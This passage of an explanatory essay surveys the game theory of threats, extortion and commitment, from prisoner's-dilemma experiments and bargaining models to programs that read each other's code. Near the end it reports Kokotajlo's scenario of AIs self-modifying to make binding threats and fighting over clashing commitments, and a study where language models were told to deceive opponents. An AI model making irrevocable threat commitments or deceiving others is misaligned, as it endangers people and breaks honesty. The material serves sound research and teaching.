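Extortion also does badly when successful strategies spread through a population, because extortioners can't exploit each other. An extortioner with a factor of 2 gets 2.0 against a PSO Gambler, who gets 1.5. But two PSO Gamblers get 3 each, while two extortioners get 1 each. In Chen and Fu's simulated population of 100, extortioners almost disappeared when selection was strong. The extortioner outdoes the PSO Gambler only in a population of two.

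*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) extends this to spatially structured populations. It mixes extortioners and PSO Gamblers with players who always cooperate. The long-term share of PSO Gamblers stayed almost constant as the extortion factor rose, and they limited the damage extortioners did to cooperation.

### Do people give in to extortion?

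Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what kind of opponent it was or how long the game would last. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents, mutual defection paid 10, and a player who defected alone got 50 while the other got nothing. Two of the four programs were extortionate, and the other two were generous and were not designed to earn more than the student.

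A student could expect to earn the most by always cooperating, whichever program they played. Yet students cooperated in 67.7 per cent of rounds with the generous programs and only 34.2 per cent with the extortionate ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played but less than the generous programs.

| Program | Its average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 19.2 cents |
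| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 cents |

If the students had always cooperated, the strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents a round. Each 10 per cent reduction in a student's cooperation cost this program 2.9 cents a round and the student 1.1 cents. The students were therefore giving up money to punish the program, even though it was fixed and punishment could not change it.

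The students may not have meant to punish the extortioners. They cooperated with them 30 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and still only 40 per cent in the last ten, so perhaps they had not worked out what would earn them the most. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, yet cooperation with them rose from 53 to 76 per cent. More than half of the students also said that concern for equality affected their decisions.

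A habit of reciprocating could explain part of the difference. Students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time otherwise. An extortioner cooperates less often, so someone who simply returns what she gets will cooperate less with him too, resisting the extortion without noticing it.

People resist extortion less when they know that resistance won't change their opponent's behaviour. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortion could earn more than generosity in a longer game in which the subjects knew they were playing a computer. Resisting less is sensible in that situation, and the result suggests that some of the resistance in the earlier experiment came from a hope of changing the other player's behaviour.

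Human extortioners can be just as unyielding if they have a reason to be. Becks and Milinski tested this in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), in which people played each other for 49 rounds and some could win a €10 bonus for being competitive. Excluding the bonus, players who behaved like extortioners earned less than generous players in a group with no bonus. Their partners often defected in response, at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners were no more cooperative in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. With the bonus included, extortion was profitable. Like the vindictive man's changed preferences, the bonus meant that refusal could no longer make extortion a losing strategy.

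Power over one's partners can also help an extortioner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski gave one player in each group a stronger position than the others. In the version where players could be replaced, 13 of the 29 stronger players behaved like extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents, while the other stronger players averaged 22.1. The extortioners' weaker partners averaged only 16.1 cents, yet they cooperated at least as much as the other stronger players' partners. A target who refuses may lose her place in the game, so she has more at stake than the next round's payoff.

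Groups seem to want extortioners to represent them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016) describes an experiment in which subgroups elected representatives to decide how much each subgroup would contribute to a common target. Many voters favoured representatives who contributed less and got the other subgroups to make up the shortfall. Stubborn agents, whom Schelling recommended for resisting demands, are equally useful for making them.

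Whether extortion succeeds between ordinary players also depends on whether giving in is a stable response. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort more than their opponents earned, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

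## When both sides can commit

Parfit's slave can free herself by becoming a threat-ignorer only because the threatener foolishly failed to commit himself in advance to keep threatening her even if she became one. If he had, becoming a threat-ignorer would get them both killed, and she would do better to keep working.

She could answer by resolving to ignore even threateners who have bound themselves in this way, and he could resolve to disregard her resolution. These further steps change nothing. Once he will threaten her whatever she does, and she will refuse whatever he does, neither can become any more committed. (Programs that can read each other have another option, which is to make each commitment depend on the other.)

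### The commitment game

Suppose each decides whether to bind themselves without seeing the other's decision. He can bind himself to keep threatening her and to carry out any threat she refuses, and she can bind herself to refuse. If he doesn't bind himself, he is never self-denying, so his threats are empty and she can safely ignore them. As before, her work from now on adds 40 to his payoff and takes 40 from hers, and an explosion takes 100 from each. The table lists his payoff first.

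| | She binds herself | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| He binds himself | −100, −100 | 40, −40 |
| He doesn't | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies. In one, only he binds himself, and she works for him. In the other, only she binds herself, and he leaves her alone. There is no equilibrium where both bind themselves, because each would do better not to, or where neither does, because he would do better to bind himself.

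The equilibrium that favours her is the weaker of the two, because binding herself makes her 60 worse off if he has also bound himself and makes no difference to her if he hasn't. As in Bagwell's game, even a small fee for binding oneself would therefore leave slavery as the only equilibrium in pure strategies. He should bind himself unless he thinks the chance that she has bound herself is above 2/7, the same limit as when he knew only how common threat-ignorers were.

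The outcome changes if one of them can visibly commit first, because the other then has to back down to avoid −100. He would back down by leaving her alone, and she would by giving in. Schelling gives a half-serious example of two drivers who both want the right of way. The first to become fully and visibly insured wins, because he no longer has a reason to avoid a collision. No company will then insure the other driver, so she can't do the same.

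Someone who cannot receive messages can have an advantage over someone who can. If the target knows the threatener is out of reach, she can't deter him by committing to ignore his threat, and she has to consider that he may already be committed. But Schelling adds that she might pretend not to know he is out of reach. He would then have to worry that she had committed herself, expecting him to hear of it.

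If both have bound themselves, they still have a reason to undo one of the commitments before the bomb goes off. But they disagree about which one, because she goes free if his is undone and back to work if hers is. Schelling thinks two people in this position may be unable to co-operate even though both want a way out.

A target who follows a decision theory for choosing policies would refuse even a threatener who had bound himself years before she was born, if he did so because he predicted that people like her would give in. A threatener who predicts her correctly would then never bind himself. But he could also adopt a policy of threatening people whatever he predicts about them. Her refusal, like his threat, works only if the other side's policy responds to it. If neither policy responds to the other, they are in the top left corner of the table, regardless of which policy is older.

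### When everybody can change

In an appendix to his 1984 book, Parfit asks what would happen if everyone in a society could acquire these dispositions. He starts from the Status Quo, in which everyone is transparent and never self-denying, and concludes that each person would probably do better as both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer. The two dispositions are closely related, since ignoring threats can be described as carrying out a threat to ignore them.

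Parfit gives no numbers, but the island payoffs can illustrate his argument. Suppose there are 101 people, and each has one chance to demand 4 from each of the others by threatening harm that would make both threatener and target lose 100. Suppose also that a threat-fulfiller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of threatening a threat-ignorer by mistake, so each loses 0.1 on average. The table shows how one person fares with each disposition, depending on how many of the other 100 have become both threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers.

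| Her disposition | None of the others | Half of them | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never self-denying | 0 | −200 | −400 |
| Threat-ignorer only | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Threat-fulfiller only | 400 | −5 | −410 |
| Both | 400 | 190 | −20 |

Someone who only ignores threats never does better than the Status Quo, which is 0 here. The disposition to ignore threats is worth most when everyone else is a threat-fulfiller. Threat-fulfillers gain from people who give in, so they benefit most from their disposition when nobody else ignores threats.

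Becoming both is better for her than remaining never self-denying, whatever the others do. But if everyone becomes both, they all end up at −20 instead of 0. The first person to change gains 400, then loses 420 when the others follow. Parfit points out that if her change would cause everyone else to do the same, it would not be better for her. He thinks such copying is unlikely in a large society, so each person has reason to become both, even though they are all worse off if everyone does.

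Once everyone has changed, being a threat-fulfiller is useless, because nobody gives in. A threat-fulfiller would do better to lose that disposition, which would take her from −20 to −10. Parfit thinks she should keep ignoring threats, because even if most people were too good-natured to exploit her, a few would. If everyone stopped being a threat-fulfiller but kept ignoring others' threats, they would all be back at 0. They would stay there only as long as they kept ignoring threats, since a single threat-fulfiller could collect 400 from people who had stopped.

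Keeping promises is different because it allows agreements that benefit both sides. If everyone became trustworthy, everyone could be better off than in the Status Quo. Parfit thinks this explains why morality seems to require people to be trustworthy but not to be threat-fulfilling threat-ignorers. But he suggests that people perhaps ought to become transparent threat-ignorers if others with bad intentions have already become threat-fulfillers.

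Stubbornness can also spread because it succeeds. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1995) models people dividing a pie, with strategies that earn more becoming more common. When everyone knows the size of the pie, evolution favours people who accept any share of at least half and reject anything less. When the size is uncertain, more flexible strategies tend to survive too, and greedy strategies arise to take advantage of them. Insisting on at least half is a more discriminating strategy than that of Parfit's threat-ignorer, who would turn down even a fair share if it came with a threat.

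### Dividing a surplus

Economists have mostly studied two-sided commitment in bargaining over a surplus, a gain that neither side gets until they agree how to divide it. In Schelling's example of a house sale, the buyer would pay up to $20,000 and the seller would accept as little as $16,000, so they have $4,000 to divide. Schelling imagines a culture in which "cross my heart" is absolutely binding. If each knows the other's limit, whoever first swears to an extreme price gets almost all of the $4,000, because the other would rather accept a little than lose the sale.

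If the buyer and seller have to bargain by letter, and an oath binds as soon as it is signed, each may swear before the other's letter arrives. The buyer is then bound to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to take no less than $19,000, so there is no sale. Schelling points out that fear of this can deter both from swearing. He also considers a population in which only some people believe in the oath. The believers have the advantage, since others know that an unbeliever who names a final price is only bargaining. By the same reasoning, a target who merely announces that she will refuse is in a weak position against a threatener who can bind himself.

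The American economist Vincent Crawford built a formal model in 1982 in which commitments can fail. Two bargainers demand shares of the surplus at the same time. If their demands add up to more than the whole surplus, each privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down, and both then decide whether to do so. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford found that if a high penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. Each side is tempted to make a greedy demand because the other will probably back down, but occasionally both face penalties too high for either to do so.

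Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied a related model in 2008, in which each bargainer can pay a small cost to attempt a commitment that succeeds with a known probability. Suppose the surplus is 10, an attempt costs 0.1, and two uncommitted bargainers would split the surplus equally. If only one commitment succeeds, that bargainer takes everything, and if both succeed, neither gets anything.

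| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of conflict if both try | Payoff to each if both try | Payoff to one who doesn't try while the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4.70 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 25% | 3.65 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 64% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 100% | −0.10 | 0.00 |

In the first three rows, each bargainer does better by trying to commit, whether or not the other tries, even though both would get 5 if neither tried. If the other's commitment succeeds, a bargainer gets nothing whatever she does, so being committed too costs her only the 0.1. If the other's commitment fails, she may win everything. Ellingsen and Miettinen showed that when attempts can fail and the cost is low enough, both bargainers will try to commit once they rule out strategies that always do worse than some alternative. The probability of conflict is then the square of the chance that an attempt succeeds.

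If commitments never fail, a side that expects the other to commit saves 0.1 by not trying to do the same. Three outcomes then remain. One side takes everything in two of them, and conflict is very likely in the third.

The target on the island has less reason to take such a gamble. Giving in leaves her a life worth 60, and she is already free if neither side is bound, so she gains nothing by binding herself unseen. But if the threatener takes all 10 a period, her life as a slave is worth no more than death. Like the bargainer who faces a demand for the whole surplus, she would then lose nothing if both were committed at once, so a greedy threatener makes mutual disaster more likely.

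### Commitments that last, and deals with many people

These models allow only one attempt at commitment, before the bargaining begins. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random, and anyone whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The outcome is a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out, losing from the delay, until one gives way. A target who can survive a long dispute might hope that the threatener's commitment will lapse before hers, but the threatener can also hope that hers will lapse first.

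The ability to commit can also reverse which side has the advantage. Suppose one person proposes a split and the other can only accept or reject it. If both care only about money, the proposer takes nearly everything. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2015), Miettinen and Perea show that the responder can take the surplus instead if both can commit beforehand. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because he can wait to see which offers the responder has committed to reject and then offer just enough for her to accept. Staying flexible lets him avoid a conflict, but it also lets her exploit him by committing to a high demand.

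Conflict is less likely if both sides know how much they would lose by backing down. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta studies bargainers who lose something by conceding and whose power to commit depends on what they have demanded. Bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, because they would not stick to a plan that both would want to renegotiate. If the losses from conceding are very large, the model predicts a single division, the Kalai solution, which shares the gains in a fixed proportion. Other equilibria involve delay.

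With more than two parties, the voting rule affects whether commitment wastes surplus. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models a group in which each member can declare that she will reject any proposal that gives her less than a certain amount, and these declarations bind with a known probability. If a deal needs everyone's agreement, there is always an equilibrium in which some of the surplus is wasted. Under any majority rule, including one that requires a large majority, every equilibrium is efficient. A commitment to refuse gives a member less power under majority rule, because the others may be able to make a deal without her.

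### When either side may be stubborn

In the last section's reputation models, only the target had a reputation for refusing. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study two bargainers who may each be obstinate. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share, accepts any offer of at least that much, and rejects anything less. Ordinary bargainers can imitate her. Both sides dislike delay and can make frequent offers. If one reveals that she is ordinary while the other may still be obstinate, she soon has to accept the other's demand. Neither wants to reveal this first, so the result is another war of attrition.

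Suppose both sides demand 70 of a surplus of 100, each has a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate, and delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent a month. In equilibrium, each gives way at a rate of 7.5 per cent a month. By waiting a month, an ordinary bargainer loses 10 per cent of the 30 she could have by giving in, which is 3. She also gains a 7.5 per cent chance of getting 70 instead of 30, which is worth 3 on average. She is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in.

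After about 31 months, only obstinate people are still holding out. There is a 1 per cent chance that both sides are obstinate, in which case they never agree. More than 40 per cent of the surplus is lost, nearly all of it through delay. An ordinary bargainer gets 30 on average, exactly what she would have had by giving in on the first day, so when the two sides are evenly matched, neither gains anything by imitating an obstinate person.

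The contest changes greatly if one side has a stronger reputation. Suppose the target has only a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, while the threatener still has a 10 per cent chance. The target then gives way at once with 90 per cent probability. If she doesn't, her resistance raises the chance that she is obstinate to 10 per cent, and the two sides continue as equals. A small reputation for refusing threats can therefore give the target no advantage when the threatener's reputation is stronger.

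A bargainer can make up for a weak reputation for obstinacy by asking for less. Suppose a man and a woman are bargaining, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate. He demands 90 per cent of the surplus and she demands 60. He loses more from delay than she does, because she is offering him 40 per cent and he is offering her only 10. He therefore has to give way at once with a probability of about 82 per cent. Being more patient also makes a bargainer stronger.

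Abreu and Gul also find that the delay disappears as obstinate people become very rare on both sides, provided such people could make many different demands. Each side's share then depends on its patience, so someone who minds delay half as much as her opponent gets about two thirds. If instead someone is almost certain to be obstinate, an ordinary opponent gives her what she demands, and only another obstinate person holds out. Parfit's threat-ignorer wants to be in that position, but she can reach it by holding out only if she would survive the harm, so the model fits a strike or a siege better than the island bomb.

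### What people do with the power to commit

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. As the model predicts, subjects imitated the obstinate types that the researchers had introduced. There were also signs that some people instead made opening demands that conceded to the other side.

When people can make commitments that are certain to hold, they often ask for less than they could get. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, divide €12 in pairs. A proposer suggested a split, and if the responder rejected it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. The students played 16 rounds, each with a new partner. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to reject anything below an amount she chose, and the proposer saw her choice.

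A responder who cared only about money would demand €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 he could get without a deal, but none did. In the versions with commitment, responders demanded about €6.45 on average, and the most common demand was €6, an equal split. Proposers in the ordinary game, who had a similar strategic advantage, were much greedier.

In another version, both sides could commit at the same time. Proposers had nothing to gain by committing, because they could wait and match the responder's demand, but many committed to an equal split too. By the late rounds, almost no money was lost to disagreement in either version with commitment, while rejections still wasted money in the ordinary game. Chlaß and Miettinen think the students may have been returning fair treatment, or may have cared about having equal opportunities.

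An equal split is an obvious position for both sides to commit to, and the two commitments are compatible. The target on the island has no such compromise, because she thinks any forced labour is unfair. The students also risked a few euros at a time, and none had started by threatening the other player.

Other experiments give less reason to expect people to avoid a clash. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both the lowest offer they would accept and a penalty for backing down. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the commitment credible, but responders commonly chose one that was too small. Both sides could commit in this study, and some responders learned what the proposer had done before choosing, but this had no noticeable effect on their commitments. If the target and the threatener on the island likewise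 ignored each other's commitments, committing first would protect neither.

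## Agents that can read each other's programs

When the threatener and the target commit without seeing each other's choice, both may end up bound, the target to refuse and the threatener to carry out the threat. They might avoid this if each could make its commitment depend on the other's. Game theorists study this possibility using computer programs that read each other's code before playing the game.

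### Program equilibrium

The standard model of agents that can read each other's programs comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the other player's program and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

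In Tennenholtz's example, two players each submit a program to play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise, so both cooperate. A player who submitted any other program would face defection and get at most the payoff from mutual defection.

In the island game with a single demand, his program determines whether he threatens her, and hers determines how she would respond. Suppose he carries out any threat he has made if she refuses the demand. The table lists his payoff first.

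| | She gives in | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens her | 4, −4 | −100, −100 |
| He leaves her alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose they submit these programs:

- **His:** If her program gives in to threats, threaten her. Otherwise leave her alone.
- **Hers:** Refuse.

He leaves her alone, and this is a program equilibrium. He can't get more than 0 from a program that always refuses, and 0 is the most she can get from any program. But the following pair is an equilibrium too:

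- **His:** Threaten her.
- **Hers:** If his program threatens her whatever her program is, give in. Otherwise refuse.

Now he gets 4, the most he can get, and she gets −4, because any program that refused him would leave her with −100.

The model assumes that the code a player reads is the code that will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a player may be unable to inspect all of an opponent's code, or the opponent may change it after the inspection. If the target could rewrite her program after the threatener had read it, reading it would give him no more evidence that she would refuse than a promise would.

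### What conditional commitments allow

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a general result about commitments that depend on each other. They define a "commitment device" as anything that chooses a player's action in response to the other player's device, such as a program or a lawyer with fixed instructions. For any two-person game with finitely many actions, they construct a set of devices under which an outcome is an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player can guarantee. Each player can still play the original game without a device.

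A player's guaranteed payoff is the lowest that the other player could force on them if they responded as well as possible. On the island, the threatener can always get 0 by leaving the target alone, and the target can always get at least −4 by giving in. The theorem therefore allows the outcome where he leaves her alone, the outcome where he coerces her, and mixtures of the two. It even allows an outcome where he leaves her alone 48 per cent of the time, she gives in 50 per cent of the time, and the bomb explodes the other 2 per cent. He then averages 0 and she averages −4, which are their guaranteed payoffs.

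To reach one of these outcomes, both players choose devices that name it. If the outcome involves chance, each player also submits a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so neither player can bias the result. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for players who randomise separately. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, two equally treated players can get at most 3⅛ each by randomising separately, but can get 5 each with a shared lottery.

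If the devices name different outcomes, each takes the action that limits the other player to their guarantee. On the island, his device threatens and hers refuses. Neither player can therefore gain by departing alone from an agreed outcome. If she departs, he threatens her, and she can do no better than give in. If he departs, she refuses all threats, and he can do no better than leave her alone. But if he names the coerced outcome and she names the one without threats, both punishments take effect and the bomb explodes.

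The theorem doesn't determine which outcome the agents will name. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination, and suggest that talking beforehand would help people sign the same contract. Talking helps less when the two sides want different contracts.

Transparency is more clearly useful in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with programs that had only partial information about each other. Giving the programs more information increased both the cooperation that could survive in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread. On the island, both players want to avoid the explosion, but no outcome is better for both of them than either coercion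 or being left in peace. Reading each other's programs can help them avoid the explosion, but it doesn't give either player a reason to accept the outcome the other prefers.

### Three pairings of programs

Suppose first that his program threatens her regardless of what hers does, and that hers adapts to his. Her program cannot prevent the threat, so it gives in, and she loses 4. Her ability to read his code has made her easier to exploit. If he knows that her program adapts, he has no reason to write one that adapts to hers.

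If her program refuses no matter what his does, and his adapts to hers, she has the advantage instead. His program finds that a threat would lead to an explosion, so it doesn't threaten her.

If two programs adapt to each other, each one's choice depends on what the other will do. Suppose the first threatens if the second would give in, and the second gives in if the first would threaten. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. There are also two consistent outcomes: the first threatens and the second gives in, or the first doesn't threaten and the second refuses to give in. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) observes that no finite amount of working through rules like these picks one outcome.

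Some combinations of rules have no consistent outcome. In Kalai and colleagues' example, two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by requiring each shop to say what it will charge in response to each possible advertisement, instead of each possible price.

Two programs that adapt therefore need some way to stop going round in circles, and the choice of method can decide who wins.

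#### Comparing the text

Tennenholtz's program only checks whether the other program is identical, so it always finishes. But a program that expressed the same rule slightly differently would fail the test. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and prefer programs that run each other, because these respond the same way to any two programs that behave the same.

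#### Sometimes acting without looking

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program for the prisoner's dilemma that occasionally cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its action. The chain of simulations ends as soon as one of the programs acts without looking.

On the island, one player would want his program to threaten when it doesn't look at the other's program, and the other player would want hers to refuse when it doesn't look at his. Suppose each program does this 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs the other program and adapts. He then threatens about 51 per cent of the time, and she is set to refuse about 51 per cent of the time. The programs draw their random numbers separately, so the bomb explodes in about 26 per cent of cases.

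If he raised his figure to 10 per cent and she lowered hers to 1 per cent, he would threaten her 92 per cent of the time and she would refuse only 9 per cent of the time. Each player therefore gains influence by looking less often than the other. A program that never looks has the most influence, but two such programs are certain to blow up the island.

#### Searching for proofs

A program can also search for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do. Duclaux and colleagues describe DupocBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough. We might have expected them to defect, since each seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end.

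The same method can produce any of the main outcomes on the island. For simplicity, suppose each program can tell whether a proof exists, however long it is.

| When he threatens | When she gives in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only if he can prove she will give in | Only if she can prove he will threaten | He threatens and she gives in |
| Unless he can prove she will refuse | Unless she can prove he will leave her alone | He leaves her alone |
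| Only if he can prove she will give in | Unless she can prove he will leave her alone | He leaves her alone |
| Unless he can prove she will refuse | Only if she can prove he will threaten | The bomb explodes |

In the top row, suppose there were a proof that he will threaten and she will give in. Each program would find its half of the proof and act on it, so the statement would be true. Anyone who reads the code can therefore prove that the statement is true if it has a proof. The logician Martin Löb proved that when a proof system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and she gives in. The same reasoning leads to peace in the next row, even though his program sounds more aggressive.

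In the bottom row, she refuses only if she fails to find a proof that he will threaten. To prove that she will refuse, he would therefore have to prove that her search will fail. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent proof system of the usual kind can't prove that its own searches will fail. He finds no proof that she will refuse, so he threatens. For the same reason, she finds no proof that he will threaten, so she refuses. In the row above, both searches also fail, but he leaves her alone without discovering that she would have given in.

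### The race to commit

A player who expects the other to adapt does best to commit himself regardless of what the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when both sides reason this way. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, even if somebody arranged those consequences to exploit them. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation to protect, so each wants to commit before the other.

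Kokotajlo uses "before" to refer to how much each agent has learned about the other when choosing a commitment, not to clock time. If the target has not settled her own policy when she works out that the threatener is bound to threaten her, she will give in, even if she lives a century before he does. Each therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other. Adopting an updateless decision theory is one way to do this, because it resembles making many commitments at once.

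Two agents who commit without knowing about each other may make commitments that clash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies heavily but disagree about what counts as bullying, so they go to war when they meet years later. One considers anyone a bully who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

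The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide, and the second can use no more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two thirds of its maximum, which is 6.67 for the first and 3.33 for the second. If the first has committed to fight unless it gets 6.67, and the second unless it gets 5, they will fight, though neither set out to take more than a fair share.

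Kokotajlo argued that intelligent agents might see this danger and still commit too early. They have a reason to learn more first, but they also fear that the other side will commit while they are learning. Both would be better off waiting, but either may gain by committing early. He was not reassured that people seldom fight ruinous battles over threats, because an artificial agent could bind itself by altering its own code, and others might find its threats easier to believe than a person's. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but he recalled once resolving to be updateless himself and was glad he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

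A waiting period might reduce the danger. Agents would announce their commitments but could withdraw them before they took effect, depending on what the others had announced. The players on the island would then discover a clash in time to avoid it. They would still have to settle who should withdraw, and each might try to commit in advance to not withdrawing.

### Can both sides ignore exploitation?

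Suppose a threatener writes a program that threatens the target whether or not she would give in. If he wrote it only because he expected her to give in, a capable target might refuse. If he can foresee her refusal, he has no reason to write the program, just as he had no reason to make himself vindictive. Nobody would then gain by committing first, so there would be no race to commit. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to avoid such races, but Soto is less confident.

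DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident. He and other critics point out that the threatener can reason the same way the target does. The target made her program always refuse because she expected the threatener to back down. When the threatener reads the program, he can decide not to let it influence him and threaten her anyway. If she could foresee this, she would have no reason to write it.

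She may answer that he is exploiting her and she is only defending herself. That is a good moral distinction, but it doesn't give him a selfish reason to back down. We can't predict that he will without knowing something about his policy as well as hers.

The payoffs on the island hardly favour either side. Suppose coercion and peace are equally likely when both adapt, so he averages 2 and she averages −2. If she refuses regardless with probability q, he expects 4 − 104q from threatening regardless and 2(1 − q) from adapting, so threatening regardless is better for him if q is below 1.96 per cent. By a similar calculation, refusing regardless is better for her if the chance that he threatens regardless is below 2.04 per cent.

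Each refusal makes threats less profitable, which helps other targets too. Targets therefore have a reason to support one another, which might work in their favour. Glass studied a strategy that cooperates with most cooperative players but not with those who are also generous to exploiters. Threat-ignorers could similarly refuse to deal with anyone who gives in to threats, which would make giving in less attractive.

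Agents who might either make or receive threats would also have a reason to prefer a general rule against them. If they were equally likely to do either, the gains and losses of 4 would cancel out, and only the explosions would matter. This argument wouldn't persuade the man on the island, who already knows he has the bomb.

Threateners have advantages of their own. They can look for targets who adapt and avoid those who refuse. If they can't tell the two apart, they can still profit by threatening everybody, as long as refusers are rare. A powerful threatener may also be able to reduce his own loss from carrying out a threat, which makes ignoring the target's commitment less risky. Nobody has shown that either side's advantages must outweigh the other's.

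### Experiments with language models

Formal proofs about ordinary programs are hard to find, but a language model can often work out roughly what a program does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. Researchers have mostly tested whether models that can see each other's programs or commitments will cooperate, rather than whether they give in to ruinous threats.

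Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent who always cooperated. The best performer, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled all the names in the code.

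If a threatener could read the target that well, a target who expected endless demands would gain by ignoring threats, though one who expected only a single demand would not. But predicting cooperation in a harmless game may be easier than predicting how a program would respond to a bomb threat, especially if the program's author wanted to mislead whoever reads it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs and revise them over ten rounds, each time after seeing their opponents' code from the previous round. They told some models to deceive their opponents where this would help. These models tried to exploit others, sometimes with feints, but did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

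In Glass's tournament, the strategies were short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, could split 60 units equally or keep them all, and could base that choice on the text of the other player's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the dictator would do. The highest-scoring of the nine strategies shared only with players who would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last. When the winning strategy played against itself, its rule allowed either sharing or taking, and the model chose sharing.

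The dictator earns more by taking than by sharing, so a strategy that takes from selfish players gives what Parfit calls a warning rather than a threat. Its success is therefore weak evidence about threats that would hurt the threatener too.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to help models cooperate. Without any help, recent models consistently defected in one-off games. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts that attached payments to their actions, or let a mediator decide for them. The mediator's plan was public, and its choices depended on which players had used it, so a model could commit to cooperate on the condition that others did too.

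These arrangements work because every player can gain from an agreement. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models negotiated binding contracts over several resources and performed poorly when the players' positions were unequal. The island is an extreme case of inequality because only one player has a bomb, and a contract to leave the target alone would give him nothing he didn't already have.

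## Giving in some of the time, and redirecting threats

If the threatener and the target on the island both commit themselves completely, the bomb is certain to go off. The target can reduce that danger by committing less fully, because refusing only some threats can still leave the threatener worse off on average for making them.

### How often a target has to refuse

Suppose the threatener makes a single demand of 4 and carries out any threat that the target refuses. If he knows that she gives in with probability g, a threat brings him an average of

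4g − 100(1 − g) = 104g − 100.

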